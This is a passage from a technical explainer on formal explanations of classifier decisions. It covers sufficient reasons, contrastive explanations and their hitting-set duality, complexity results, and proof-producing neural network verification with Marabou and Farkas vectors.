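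Their example is a tree that recognises a type of orchid from four features: (1) fragrant flowers, (2) one or two leaves, (3) large flowers and (4) sympodial growth. A plant with all four gets "yes". The tree's seven "no" endpoints give the candidates {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3, 4}, {2, 4}, {3, 4} and {4}. Changing feature 4 alone can flip the class, so the larger candidates containing it are not minimal. The contrastive explanations are therefore {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {4}.

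The same plant has two sufficient reasons, {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}. No single path produces either of them, because a sufficient set must block all seven paths to "no". Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard. A single decision can also have a huge number of sufficient reasons. Audemard and colleagues report a decision tree for handwritten digits in which one image has 482,185,073,664. For trees trained on the Adult dataset, no tested decision had more than 470 contrastive explanations, while at least one had more than 10²⁵ sufficient reasons.

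### Ensembles and additive models

Popular classifiers such as random forests and XGBoost combine many small trees. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that for ensembles of decision trees and for ensembles of linear models such as perceptrons, checking sufficiency is coNP-complete, finding the fewest changes is NP-complete, and finding a smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. These match the entries for multilayer networks in the table above. Each member of the ensemble is easy to check by itself, but combining their votes makes these problems hard even when the members are tiny.

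Reducing the number of members helps with trees but not with linear models. With trees, a checker can try every combination of one endpoint from each tree, discard those that no completion reaches, and add up the votes for the rest. Three trees with 100 endpoints each give a million combinations, while a hundred trees with three endpoints each have the same 300 endpoints but give about 5 × 10⁴⁷. For a fixed number of trees the work is polynomial, so Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones where explanations matter. Their recommendation considers only computation, not whether the few deep trees would classify as accurately.

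An ensemble of two linear models is enough to make the check hard. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of numbers adds up to exactly a given target. One model can test whether a selection's total is at least the target, and the other whether it is at most the target, so both output "yes" only when the total equals the target. If the ensemble outputs "yes" only when both models do, deciding whether it ever outputs "yes" means solving the selection problem.

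An additive model applies a separate function to each feature, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. A perceptron is the simplest case. The checker can use the same shortcut for any additive model, setting each free feature to its worst value and running the model once, but must first find that value for each function. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that whether sufficiency is easy to check depends on this step.

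If each feature has only a few possible values, the checker can try them all, however complicated the functions are. If the functions are smooth curves made of cubic pieces, the checker can use calculus to find the lowest point, even over a continuous range. But if a function is a neural network and its feature has a vast range of values, finding the worst value can be as hard as the original problem. A single number with 300 binary digits can represent 300 yes/no variables, so a function of one feature can encode a whole logical formula. In this case, checking sufficiency is coNP-complete, and finding the fewest changes is NP-complete.

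For these additive models, changing only the domain can make an easy question intractable. Bassan and colleagues find no such effect for decision trees, tree ensembles or ordinary neural networks. For additive models, they suggest dividing each feature's range into a small number of bins, which is a standard step in training many of them. If the model itself receives only the binned values, the claim still covers every value in the range. If someone introduces the bins only to compute the explanation, the claim covers just one representative value per bin, and the model could change class at a value in between.

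### Weaker and stronger claims

A sufficiency claim can be relaxed to cover 95% of completions instead of every completion, but finding a minimal set can then become harder. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites an earlier result that finding a minimal set of this probabilistic kind is NP-hard even for decision trees, where finding an ordinary sufficient reason takes polynomial time. The difficulty arises because adding a feature to the set can lower the percentage.

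Suppose a classifier with two yes/no features outputs "no" only for (1, 0), and the instance is (1, 1). With nothing fixed, three of the four inputs get "yes", or 75%. Fixing feature 1 at 1 leaves (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the share falls to 50%. If the required share is 70%, the empty set passes but the larger set {1} fails. Removing features one at a time is therefore unreliable here, as it was with the masked photographs.

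Contrastive claims can also become harder to prove if they guarantee a change of class, rather than just the possibility of one. Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation with this guarantee a "conjunctive counterfactual explanation". In their example, a classifier outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both 1, or if feature 3 is 1. The instance (1, 0, 0) gets 0. The input (1, 1, 0) gets 1, so it is a witness that changing feature 2 can flip the class. The stronger claim is that if feature 1 keeps its value, setting feature 2 to 1 will always flip the class, whatever the value of feature 3. This means that {1, 2} is a sufficient set for the witness, which one run of the classifier cannot prove in general.

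Some contrastive explanations are also defined as guarantees. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) defines a "global contrastive explanation" for a class as a combination of feature values such that every input containing it gets some other class. A witness proves a contrastive claim only if the claim is that some input gets another class, so readers have to check the definition.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

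The completeness results concern all networks of a given kind, as their size grows. They imply that no method can check all of them quickly, unless every problem in NP has a quick solution. They don't imply that a particular trained network is hard to check, or that a particular true claim about it lacks a short proof. For example, if all the weights on the free features are 0, sufficiency can be proved in one line. The networks in the hardness proofs were built to encode logical formulas rather than trained on data. Barceló and colleagues list this focus on the worst case as a limitation of their analysis.

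Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree's decision is NP-hard, but experimental results are encouraging. Audemard and colleagues used a constraint solver to search for these reasons in trees trained on 90 datasets. For 87 of the datasets, they found every smallest sufficient reason for every decision they tested. For the other three, the search reached their limit of 10,000 reasons on a few decisions. The median time for completed searches exceeded one second on only two datasets. Some of the trees were large, averaging about 13,800 nodes for the biggest of the datasets they describe in detail.

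Neural networks have been harder to verify. Exact verifiers typically compute a quick lower bound on the margin by which the instance's class outscores the others, and split the problem into cases wherever the bound is too loose to decide. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports considerable progress in efficiency, but adds that challenging properties often still can't be verified with reasonable computing resources. Complexity theory cannot predict which properties of a trained network will be hard to verify, so in practice people run a verifier and see whether it finishes.

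## What evidence can support a sufficiency claim instead?

Some models are simple enough that we can check any sufficiency claim exactly and quickly. For neural networks, a verifier can search for a completion that the network puts in another class and, if there is none, produce a proof that a separate program can check. When the search is too slow, random sampling can show that such completions are rare, though not that there are none.

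### Models with a known worst completion

The previous section checked a perceptron with yes/no features by setting each free feature to its worst value. The same method works for features with real values, where no one could try all the completions. Suppose a perceptron scores loan applications on income, savings and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

score = 2 · income + savings − 3 · debt

The perceptron approves applications that score at least 5. An applicant with income 9, savings 4 and debt 2 scores 18 + 4 − 6 = 16, so it approves her application. To check whether {income, debt} is sufficient, we set savings to 0, its worst value, and get 18 + 0 − 6 = 12. This is still above 5, and every other savings value gives at least as high a score, so the set is sufficient.

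The sufficient reason is also minimal, because neither income nor debt is sufficient alone. If only income is fixed, the worst completion has no savings and a debt of 10, and scores −12. If only debt is fixed, the worst completion scores −6. The perceptron declines both completions.

In general, let feature i have weight wᵢ and range from lᵢ to uᵢ. The lowest score of any completion of X is

Σ wᵢvᵢ (over i ∈ X) + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) (over i ∉ X)

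For a declined application, the checker computes the highest score instead, with max in place of min.

A similar shortcut works for monotone classifiers, in which raising a feature can never move an input to a lower class. A lender's classes, for example, might be "decline", "refer" and "approve", in ascending order. To check whether a set of features is sufficient, we run the classifier on two completions, one with all the free features at their lowest allowed values and one with them all at their highest. If both get the instance's class, every other completion does too, so the set is sufficient. If either gets a different class, that completion shows that the set isn't sufficient.

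These two runs are enough even if the classifier is a forest of a thousand trees that the checker can't see inside. But the checker must know that the classifier is monotone, which is a claim about every input. This may follow from the design, for example if a network has only non-negative weights and ReLU neurons. If someone has only observed monotone behavior on test data, the two runs prove nothing about the other completions.

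For a decision tree, the checker inspects the endpoints with a different class. In the previous section's orchid tree, reaching any of the seven "no" endpoints requires changing feature 1 or feature 4, so {1, 4} is sufficient. The set {2, 3} isn't sufficient, because changing feature 4 alone leads to "no".

Barceló and colleagues proved that no comparable shortcut works for all ReLU networks unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly. A single neuron is easy to analyse because each input moves its weighted sum in a known direction. With several layers, raising a feature may increase one neuron's output and decrease another's, and the worst value of one feature can depend on the values of the others.

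### Turning the claim into a query

To check whether X is sufficient, a verifier runs the same query as for a contrastive claim, with the features in X fixed and the rest free. It looks for a completion in which some rival class scores at least as high as the instance's class.

With ten classes, there can be a separate query for each of the nine possible rivals. If any query has a solution, that solution is a completion with another class (or a tie), and running the network on it confirms this. If none of the nine has a solution, X is sufficient.

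Isac and colleagues developed a way of proving that a query has no solution, and in 2022 they illustrated it with a toy network. In a slightly simplified version, the network has two inputs and two ReLU neurons, and computes:

- b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and f₁ = relu(b₁)
- b₂ = −2f₁ and f₂ = relu(b₂)
- y = f₂

The input x₁ ranges from 2 to 3, and x₂ from −1 to 1. The query is whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. We can read this as a sufficiency claim if we suppose that the two ranges form the domain and the classifier outputs "alert" when y is between 0.25 and 0.5, and "clear" otherwise. The instance (2, 0) gives y = 0, so it is "clear". The empty set is sufficient for this decision exactly when the query has no solution.

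### Splitting the network into linear cases

Without the ReLU neurons, the query would contain only linear equations and bounds, and standard algorithms can quickly decide whether such a system has a solution. The verifier therefore starts by ignoring the rule that links each ReLU neuron's input b to its output f, except for the requirement that f can't be negative.

For the toy network, this simplified system has a solution with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, b₁ = 1, f₁ = 0, b₂ = 0 and f₂ = y = 0.25. The network can't produce these values, because relu(b₁) = relu(1) = 1, while f₁ is 0. The verifier therefore has to restore the ReLU rule.

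It does so by splitting the query into two cases. A ReLU neuron is inactive if b is at most 0, and then f = 0. It is active if b is at least 0, and then f = b. Each case is linear. In the toy network, splitting on the first neuron and then, in the active case, on the second gives three cases:

1. The first neuron is inactive, so b₁ is at most 0. But x₁ is at least 2 and x₂ at most 1, so b₁ is at least 1.
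2. The first neuron is active and the second is inactive, so f₂ = 0. But y equals f₂ and must be at least 0.25.
3. Both neurons are active, so b₂ is at least 0. But f₁ = b₁, which is at least 1, so b₂ is at most −2.

All three cases are impossible, so the query has no solution and the empty set is sufficient. The cases form a proof tree with the query at the root. Each branching point splits on one neuron, and each leaf is a case the verifier has refuted.

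### Refuting a leaf with a Farkas vector

A person can follow the reasoning at each leaf, but a checking program needs it in a standard form. For leaves with linear constraints there is one, the Farkas vector, which is a list of multipliers with one entry per equation. In the third case the equations are:

1. x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0
2. −2f₁ − b₂ = 0
3. f₂ − y = 0
4. b₁ − f₁ = 0
5. b₂ − f₂ = 0

The Farkas vector is (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0). The checker multiplies each equation by its entry and adds up the results. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

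−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0

The checker then maximizes the left side by setting each variable to one of its bounds, x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and b₂ = 0, which gives −4 + 2 − 0 = −2. The left side can never reach 0, so the equations have no solution within the bounds. This is the same calculation as for the loan perceptron, where each free feature took its extreme value.

In the first case, multiplying equation 1 by −1 gives −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0, whose left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1. In the second case, the bounds on f₂ contradict each other, so the proof is just the name of that variable, with no multipliers.

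Farkas' lemma guarantees that this method works for every impossible linear case. Write the equations as AV = 0, where V is the list of variables, and let l and u be their lower and upper bounds. Exactly one of two statements is true:

- Some V satisfies AV = 0 and l ≤ V ≤ u.
- Some vector w makes wᵀAV negative for every V with l ≤ V ≤ u.

So a solution is a short proof that the case is possible, and w is a short proof that it is impossible. The verifier can produce w with little extra computation, because its linear solver already adds multiples of equations to one another and the verifier only has to record the multipliers.

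To check the whole proof, a checker first confirms that the root matches the original query. It then walks down the tree, confirming at each branching point that the two branches are the active and inactive cases of one neuron. Without this step, a faulty verifier could leave out a case that contains a violation. At each leaf, the checker does the calculation above. It doesn't have to search or decide which neuron to split on, so it can be a much simpler program than the verifier.

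### Why proofs can become enormous

Each leaf has a short refutation, but the tree may have a huge number of leaves. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, and in the worst case the tree needs a leaf for a large share of them. No method can keep every proof short unless NP = coNP.

Verifiers avoid many splits by computing tighter bounds. In the toy network, the input ranges alone imply that b₁ is at least 1. The first neuron must therefore be active, so f₁ is at least 1, which makes b₂ at most −2. The second neuron must then be inactive, so f₂ is 0, which contradicts the requirement that it be at least 0.25. The verifier can therefore refute the query without splitting.

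Some deductions of this kind use the ReLU rule, which isn't a linear equation, so a Farkas vector can't express them. The proof records each one as a lemma, which contains the old bound, a Farkas vector that proves it, the new bound and the rule that connects the two. For example, if f = relu(b) and f is at most 5, then b is at most 5. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list. Lemmas reduce the number of leaves, but they also take up space in the proof.

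*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) proposes making proofs shorter by using a smaller network. Suppose two neurons each output a value between 0.4 and 0.5, and feed into a neuron in the next layer with weights 1 and 2. Together they contribute between 1.2 and 1.5 to that neuron's input. The smaller network leaves out both neurons and adds this whole interval to the input instead, so it allows every output that the original network can produce, and perhaps some others.

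One part of the full proof shows that the smaller network covers all the original's behaviour, and the other shows that the smaller network never violates the property. If the smaller network allows a violation, the verifier tests it on the original network. If the violation doesn't occur there, the verifier restores some of the detail to the smaller network and tries again. Elboher and colleagues expect this method to produce much smaller proofs, but they describe it as work in progress and report no experiments.

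### Tests on trained networks

Isac and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to produce proofs and tested it in 2022 on networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. These networks take five measurements, such as the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and recommend a turn or report "clear of conflict". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes one property that engineers wrote for them, which is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This property resembles a sufficiency claim, except that it restricts the measurements to ranges instead of fixing them at exact values.

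The test used 180 queries from 45 networks and four properties. Marabou found that 113 had no solution, and producing proofs for these increased its running time by 5.7% on average. Checking a proof was usually considerably faster than solving the query.

The proofs contained more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 per query. This is a lot for a network with five inputs, but a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible on/off combinations of 300 ReLU neurons.

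The 5.7% figure understates the full overhead of producing proofs. Some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds didn't yet support proof production, so the researchers switched them off. The proofs also didn't cover a preprocessing step, because it ran before proof production began.

The size of the proofs became a problem in later tests. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) ran the same 180 queries with a 16 GB memory limit, and 57 exceeded that limit, partly because Marabou stored every lemma it derived, including those it never used.

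Their method starts from the contradiction at each leaf, works backwards to mark every lemma that the contradiction depends on, directly or indirectly, and deletes the rest. This step alone eliminated all 57 memory failures, and the number of queries that Marabou proved to have no solution rose from 82 to 107.

A further step removes unnecessary lemmas from a contradiction. Suppose the combined equation at a leaf has a left side of at most −2, and removing a certain lemma would raise that bound to −1. Since −1 is still negative, the leaf is impossible even without the lemma. The method removes as many lemmas as it can while keeping the bound negative.

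The table gives averages for the best-performing version on six sets of networks. Proof size is the number of Farkas vectors for leaves and lemmas. Times are in seconds.

| Networks | Proof size before | Proof size after | Checking time before | Checking time after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 | 8.2 | +8.4% |
| Control systems | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 | 2.8 | +20.2% |
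| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633.5 | 365.3 | +10.0% |
| Wine types | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 | 1.9 | −1.4% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +7.3% |
| Sentence classification | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 | 1.0 | +8.1% |

Proofs shrank by 37% to 82%, and checking time fell by about 30% to 88%. Verification took 7% to 20% longer for five of the six sets and slightly less time for the wine networks.

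Even the reduced proofs are far longer than a witness. In the encoding that Isac and colleagues describe, a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLU neurons and five outputs has about 600 equations, so each vector in a proof has about 600 entries. A proof with 53,145 vectors then contains about 32 million numbers, although many are zero, while a witness against the same property would contain five.

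Checking a proof can take longer than finding it. For the handwritten digits, checking the original proofs took an average of 1,633 seconds, while finding them took 1,278. Minimising the proofs made checking faster than finding them, but 69 of the 189 digit queries still reached the five-hour time limit. The digit network has seven layers of 250 neurons, very small by the standards of current AI systems.

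### Bugs and rounding errors

Proofs are worth this effort because verifiers have bugs and rounding errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a simple example of a rounding error. If a computer adds 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracts 2²⁴, the result is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. An error like this in a bound could make a verifier discard a case that contains a real violation.

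People can also exploit such errors deliberately. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to construct adversarial images that do this, using networks trained on two standard image datasets. Someone allowed to change a network's weights or architecture can also induce wrong results in CROWN, a verifier that relies on approximate bounds. This matters if the company that wants a network certified also supplies it.

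In the 2022 test by Isac and colleagues, the checker rejected 77 of the 1.46 million leaves. These came from 16 of the 113 queries, so the other 97 proofs passed in full. The researchers then gave each rejected leaf to cvc5, a solver that doesn't rely on rounded arithmetic. It took less than 20 seconds per leaf and confirmed that all 77 cases were impossible, so the verifier's answers were right even though its refutations of those leaves were faulty. Such solvers are far too slow to verify most networks by themselves, so it makes sense to use one only for the leaves that fail.

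The checker is also a program and may have bugs. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover (*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2023). Their version calculates with exact numbers of any length, which rules out rounding errors. It was about 150 times slower than the original checker but finished within 40 minutes on every proof they tried.

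Imandra also allows programmers to prove theorems about their code. The key theorem is that if the checker accepts a Farkas vector, no values within the bounds satisfy the equations. In 2023 Desmartin and colleagues had proved only some supporting facts from linear algebra. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a later checker, Imarabou, as the first for neural networks to have a certified core. It remained an open question whether the whole implementation could be certified. Anyone who relies on such a checker still has to trust Imandra, but not the verifier's search or arithmetic.

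Even an exact checker proves its result only for an idealised network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds at every step, which can change a close decision. The verifier also receives the network as a file in a format called ONNX. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that ONNX doesn't formally define what its operations compute, so two programs may interpret the same file differently.

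One remedy is to model the deployed network's rounding in the verifier. Another is to use quantised networks, whose numbers come from a small fixed set, so these rounding errors don't arise. Otherwise, a checked proof establishes only that X is sufficient for the idealised network, which may behave differently from the network that made the decision.

### What random samples can show

If a verifier doesn't finish, we can still run the network on randomly chosen completions. Suppose 30 yes/no features are free, which gives 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) completions, and exactly one of them gets a different class. A million random samples have only a 0.09% chance of including it.

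We would need about 3.2 billion random samples to have a 95% chance of finding it. That is three times as many runs as trying every completion once, because random sampling repeats some completions.

Sampling is better at showing that bad completions are rare. If a share p of the completions is bad, the probability that n independent samples all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a million samples, this falls to 5% when p is about 3 in a million. So if a million samples include no bad completions, we can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3 in a million completions are bad. Out of 2³⁰ completions, that still allows about 3,200 bad ones.

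The bound of 3 in a million doesn't depend on how many completions there are, so sampling is usable even with 60 free features. But the number of bad completions the bound allows grows with the total. Here it allows about 3.5 trillion, and even one would make the sufficiency claim false.

About 18,400 samples are enough to estimate the share of bad completions to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the network. This is consistent with the finding of Barceló and colleagues that, under the usual assumptions, no quick method can approximate the number of completions in a class for multilayer networks. Their finding rules out quick estimates that are accurate relative to the true number, such as within 10% of it. Such an estimate of the number of bad completions would have to be exactly 0 when there are none and above 0 when there is even one, so it would show whether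 the set is sufficient.

A sampling result also requires more trust than a witness. The bound holds only if the samples are independent and uniformly random, and a list of a million good completions doesn't show how the developer chose them. The developer could have deleted the bad ones, or drawn new batches until one had no bad completions. A sceptic with access to the network can draw a fresh million, which takes little compute but means repeating the test.

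### Sufficient with high probability

Some researchers build this weaker standard into the definition of an explanation. They argue that ordinary sufficient reasons are often too large to be useful, because a single unusual completion can force another feature into the set. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues use a version that allows exceptions. For a probability distribution over inputs and a threshold δ between 0 and 1, a set X is a probabilistic sufficient reason if

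Pr(k(x) = c, given that xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ X) ≥ δ

If every completion is equally likely, this is the share of completions that get the same class as the instance. Sampling can estimate this share well unless it is very close to the threshold.

Finding a minimal set of this kind is harder because adding a feature can lower the probability, as the previous section showed.

Bassan and colleagues compare this local definition, which concerns one instance, with a global one that averages over all of them. The global measure can be read as follows. Draw an input at random, keep its values on the features in X, and draw the other features again. The measure is the probability that the class stays the same. For the previous section's classifier, which outputs "no" only for (1, 0), the two measures are as follows if all four inputs are equally likely:

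| Features in the set | Local, for the instance (1, 1) | Global |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 100% | 75% |
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% |

For example, if no features are fixed, both inputs get "yes" with probability ¾ × ¾ and both get "no" with probability ¼ × ¼, so they get the same answer with probability 62.5%.

Bassan and colleagues prove that the global measure never falls when a feature joins the set. With two classes, the reason is simple. If a share p of a group of inputs gets "yes", two random members have the same class with probability p² + (1 − p)². This probability is lowest when p is one half and rises more and more steeply as p approaches 0 or 1. Fixing another feature divides the group into subgroups whose shares average out to p. Because the curve is convex, the average agreement within the subgroups is at least as high as in the whole group.

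Removing features one at a time therefore leads to a minimal global set. For decision trees with independent features, this takes polynomial time, although the local problem is NP-hard. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, the global problem also takes polynomial time for any model that is quick to run, including a neural network, but the local problem remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

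Global and local sets differ in a similar way when the goal is to find the smallest set rather than a minimal one. If the features are independent and the dataset is fixed, adding the most useful feature at each step gives a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. For local sets, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any constant factor unless P = NP, even if the dataset has only one row.

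Bassan and colleagues call these results surprising, but the easier problem concerns an average over all inputs, not an individual decision. In the table, {1} has a global value of 75%, the average of 100% for the two inputs where feature 1 is 0 and 50% for the two where it is 1. For someone whose input is (1, 1), fixing feature 1 keeps the class the same only 50% of the time, so the global value overstates how well that feature explains her own decision.

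## How do the two kinds of explanation determine each other?

The definitions link individual sets of features, since a set is contrastive exactly when the features outside it are not sufficient. A stronger result is that anyone who has every contrastive explanation of a decision can work out every sufficient reason without running the classifier again, and vice versa.

Hitting sets link the two lists. A hitting set of a family of sets shares at least one element with each set in the family, and it is minimal if removing any element would make it miss one of those sets. Suppose three committees are {Ann, Bob}, {Bob, Cal} and {Dee}. A reporter who wants a source on every committee can talk to Bob and Dee, or to Ann, Cal and Dee. Both groups are minimal hitting sets, although one is larger.

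The theorem holds for every classifier and every instance:

- The sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations.
- The contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons.

Each contrastive explanation is a set of features whose values can be changed to move the input to another class. A set of features that guarantees the original class must therefore fix at least one feature from every contrastive explanation.

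### The proof

Let F be the set of all features, and let X and Y be sets of features. The proof has three steps.

1. Every sufficient set meets every contrastive set. Suppose X is sufficient, Y is contrastive, and they have no feature in common. Y has a witness, which differs from the instance only inside Y. The witness therefore has the instance's values on all of X, so it is a completion of X. But it gets a different class, which is impossible if X is sufficient.
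2. A set that meets every contrastive explanation is sufficient. Suppose X is not sufficient. Then some completion of X gets a different class, and this completion is a witness for F∖X, the set of features outside X. Now remove features from F∖X for as long as the set stays contrastive. What remains is a contrastive explanation with no feature in X, so X fails to meet it.
3. A set that meets every sufficient reason is contrastive. Suppose Y is not contrastive. Then F∖Y is sufficient, and removing features for as long as it stays sufficient leaves a sufficient reason with no feature in Y.

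By steps 1 and 2, the sufficient sets are exactly the hitting sets of the contrastive explanations. The minimal sufficient sets are therefore the minimal hitting sets, which is the first half of the theorem. The second half follows in the same way from steps 1 and 3.

The theorem also covers classifiers that give every input the same class. Such a classifier has no contrastive explanations to hit, so the empty set is the only minimal hitting set, and it is also the only sufficient reason. Conversely, no set can hit this sufficient reason, because no set shares an element with the empty set, so there are no contrastive explanations.

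The proof requires a finite number of features, because otherwise the removal in steps 2 and 3 might never end. It works for any classifier, any number of values per feature, and any domain, including one that leaves out impossible inputs.

### Calculating one list from the other

In the five-feature decision list, the instance (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) has the contrastive explanations {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Feature 3 is in both, so {3} is a minimal hitting set. A hitting set without feature 3 must contain feature 1 to meet the first set and feature 2 to meet the second, so the only other minimal hitting set is {1, 2}. These are the two sufficient reasons found earlier from the rules.

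The other direction starts from {1, 2} and {3}. A hitting set must contain feature 3, the only member of {3}, and at least one of features 1 and 2. The minimal hitting sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

The calculation amounts to multiplying out a logical formula. Write "or" inside each contrastive explanation and "and" between them:

(1 or 3) and (2 or 3) = (1 and 2) or 3

Each term on the right is a sufficient reason. The same calculation turns the orchid tree's contrastive explanations, {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {4}, into its sufficient reasons:

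(1 or 2) and (1 or 3) and 4 = (1 and 4) or (2 and 3 and 4)

### From faulty devices to classifiers

The theorem predates formal explainability. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) studied how to find the broken parts of a device from a description of how it should work and an observation of what it does. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would be consistent with the observation.

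Suppose one battery powers two bulbs and both are dark. The first dark bulb shows that the battery and bulb 1 cannot both be working, so {battery, bulb 1} is a conflict. So is {battery, bulb 2}. The two diagnoses are a dead battery and two dead bulbs. Each is a minimal hitting set of the conflicts, meaning that it includes at least one component from every conflict and would not if any component were removed. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are always the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) states the result using only minimal conflicts, since any set that hits those also hits the rest.

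Marques-Silva describes how to turn a classifier's decision into a diagnosis problem. Each feature is a component that works if it keeps the instance's value. The observation is that the class is something other than c, the class the classifier predicted. This is impossible if every feature works, so at least one must be faulty. A minimal conflict is a minimal set of features that cannot all keep their values if the class changes, so it is a sufficient reason. A diagnosis is a minimal set of features that, if allowed to change, make another class possible, so it is a contrastive explanation. Marques-Silva concedes that the translation can look somewhat artificial, since nothing is broken.

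Researchers on satisfiability developed the same idea for contradictory formulas. A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of conditions that cannot all be true together, but can be if any one of them is removed. A minimal correction subset is a minimal set of conditions whose removal makes the formula satisfiable. In the formula "(a or b) and (not-a or b) and not-b", the contradiction needs all three conditions, so together they form the only minimal unsatisfiable subset. Removing any one condition makes the formula satisfiable, so the minimal correction subsets are the three single conditions. Again, each family consists of the minimal hitting sets of the other.

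In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues applied this to classifiers. They combine one removable condition per feature, "feature i has the instance's value", with a permanent condition that the class is not c. These conditions cannot all hold. The minimal unsatisfiable subsets are the sufficient reasons, and the minimal correction subsets are the contrastive explanations, so their proof of the theorem is one line citing Reiter. Their contribution was to recognise that two kinds of explanation people had treated as unrelated were an instance of a known pair, which made decades of algorithms for that pair available for explaining classifiers.

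### Features in every explanation and features in none

A feature occurs in some sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation. If a sufficient reason X contains feature i, then X without i would share no feature with some contrastive explanation Y, because X is a minimal hitting set. Feature i must therefore be in Y, and it is the only feature that X and Y share. The same argument works with the two kinds exchanged. In the five-feature example, {1, 2} and {1, 3} share only feature 1.

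*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) calls a feature irrelevant to a decision if it occurs in no sufficient reason. By this corollary, an irrelevant feature occurs in no contrastive explanation either. The paper uses the distinction to criticise Shapley values, the theory behind SHAP, which divide credit for an output among the features. Its example is a classifier with four yes/no features that outputs 1 only for (0, 1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1), so the instance (1, 1, 1, 1) gets 0.

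Changing feature 1, 2 or 3 alone flips this output. The contrastive explanations are therefore {1}, {2} and {3}, the only sufficient reason is {1, 2, 3}, and feature 4 is irrelevant. Yet feature 4 has the largest absolute Shapley value, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others. This is because Shapley values are built from average outputs, and fixing feature 4 at 1 doubles the average from 3/16 to 3/8, since all three inputs with output 1 have that value. Marques-Silva concludes that Shapley values mislead people about importance. That is right if importance means helping to fix or flip this decision, but someone interested in average outputs would have reason to care about feature 4.

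The theorem also implies that if changing a single feature can flip the class, that feature belongs to every sufficient reason, because a hitting set can meet a one-element set only by containing that element. Conversely, if changing feature i alone cannot flip the class, the other features together are sufficient, so they contain a sufficient reason without i.

So one witness can prove something about every sufficient reason for a decision, even if nobody has found any of them. With 1,000 yes/no features, flipping each one in turn takes 1,000 runs of the model, and the features whose flip changes the decision are exactly those that all the sufficient reasons share. This test is quick even for a neural network whose sufficient reasons are too hard to compute.

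Ignatiev and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to distinguish real handwritten digits from fakes produced by an image generator. For a real "6", many pixels at the edge of the image were contrastive explanations by themselves. The generator often left a few grey pixels at the edges, which real digits seldom have, and the model had evidently learned to use this difference. By the corollary, every sufficient reason for calling this image real has to include all of those edge pixels, even though they have little to do with the shape of a 6. The images had 784 pixels with 16 possible values each, so 11,760 runs of the model, one for each possible change to a single pixel, are enough to find every pixel that is a contrastive explanation by itself.

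Checking whether a feature is irrelevant is much harder, because the feature may occur only in large explanations. For a decision tree, however, the complete list of contrastive explanations is quick to compute, and by the corollary, the irrelevant features are those not in that list. This avoids going through the sufficient reasons, of which there may be billions.

### What the theorem requires

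The theorem requires a complete list of one kind of explanation. Suppose someone has found only the contrastive explanation {1, 3} in the five-feature example. The minimal hitting sets of that list are {1} and {3}. The set {3} is a sufficient reason, but {1} is not, because it shares no feature with the missing explanation {2, 3}. An incomplete list still gives some information, which the next section uses, but it isn't enough to prove that a set is sufficient.

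The theorem doesn't remove the asymmetry between the two kinds of claim, because the claim that a list of contrastive sets is complete is about every input. A checker can quickly confirm all the sets on the list if each comes with a witness, but that doesn't show that none are missing. In the earlier classifier "(f(x) and z) or w", with every feature set to 0, changing w alone flips the output, so {w} is a contrastive explanation. It is the only one exactly when f is unsatisfiable. A short proof that the list is complete would therefore be a short proof that f is unsatisfiable, and such proofs presumably don't exist for every unsatisfiable formula.

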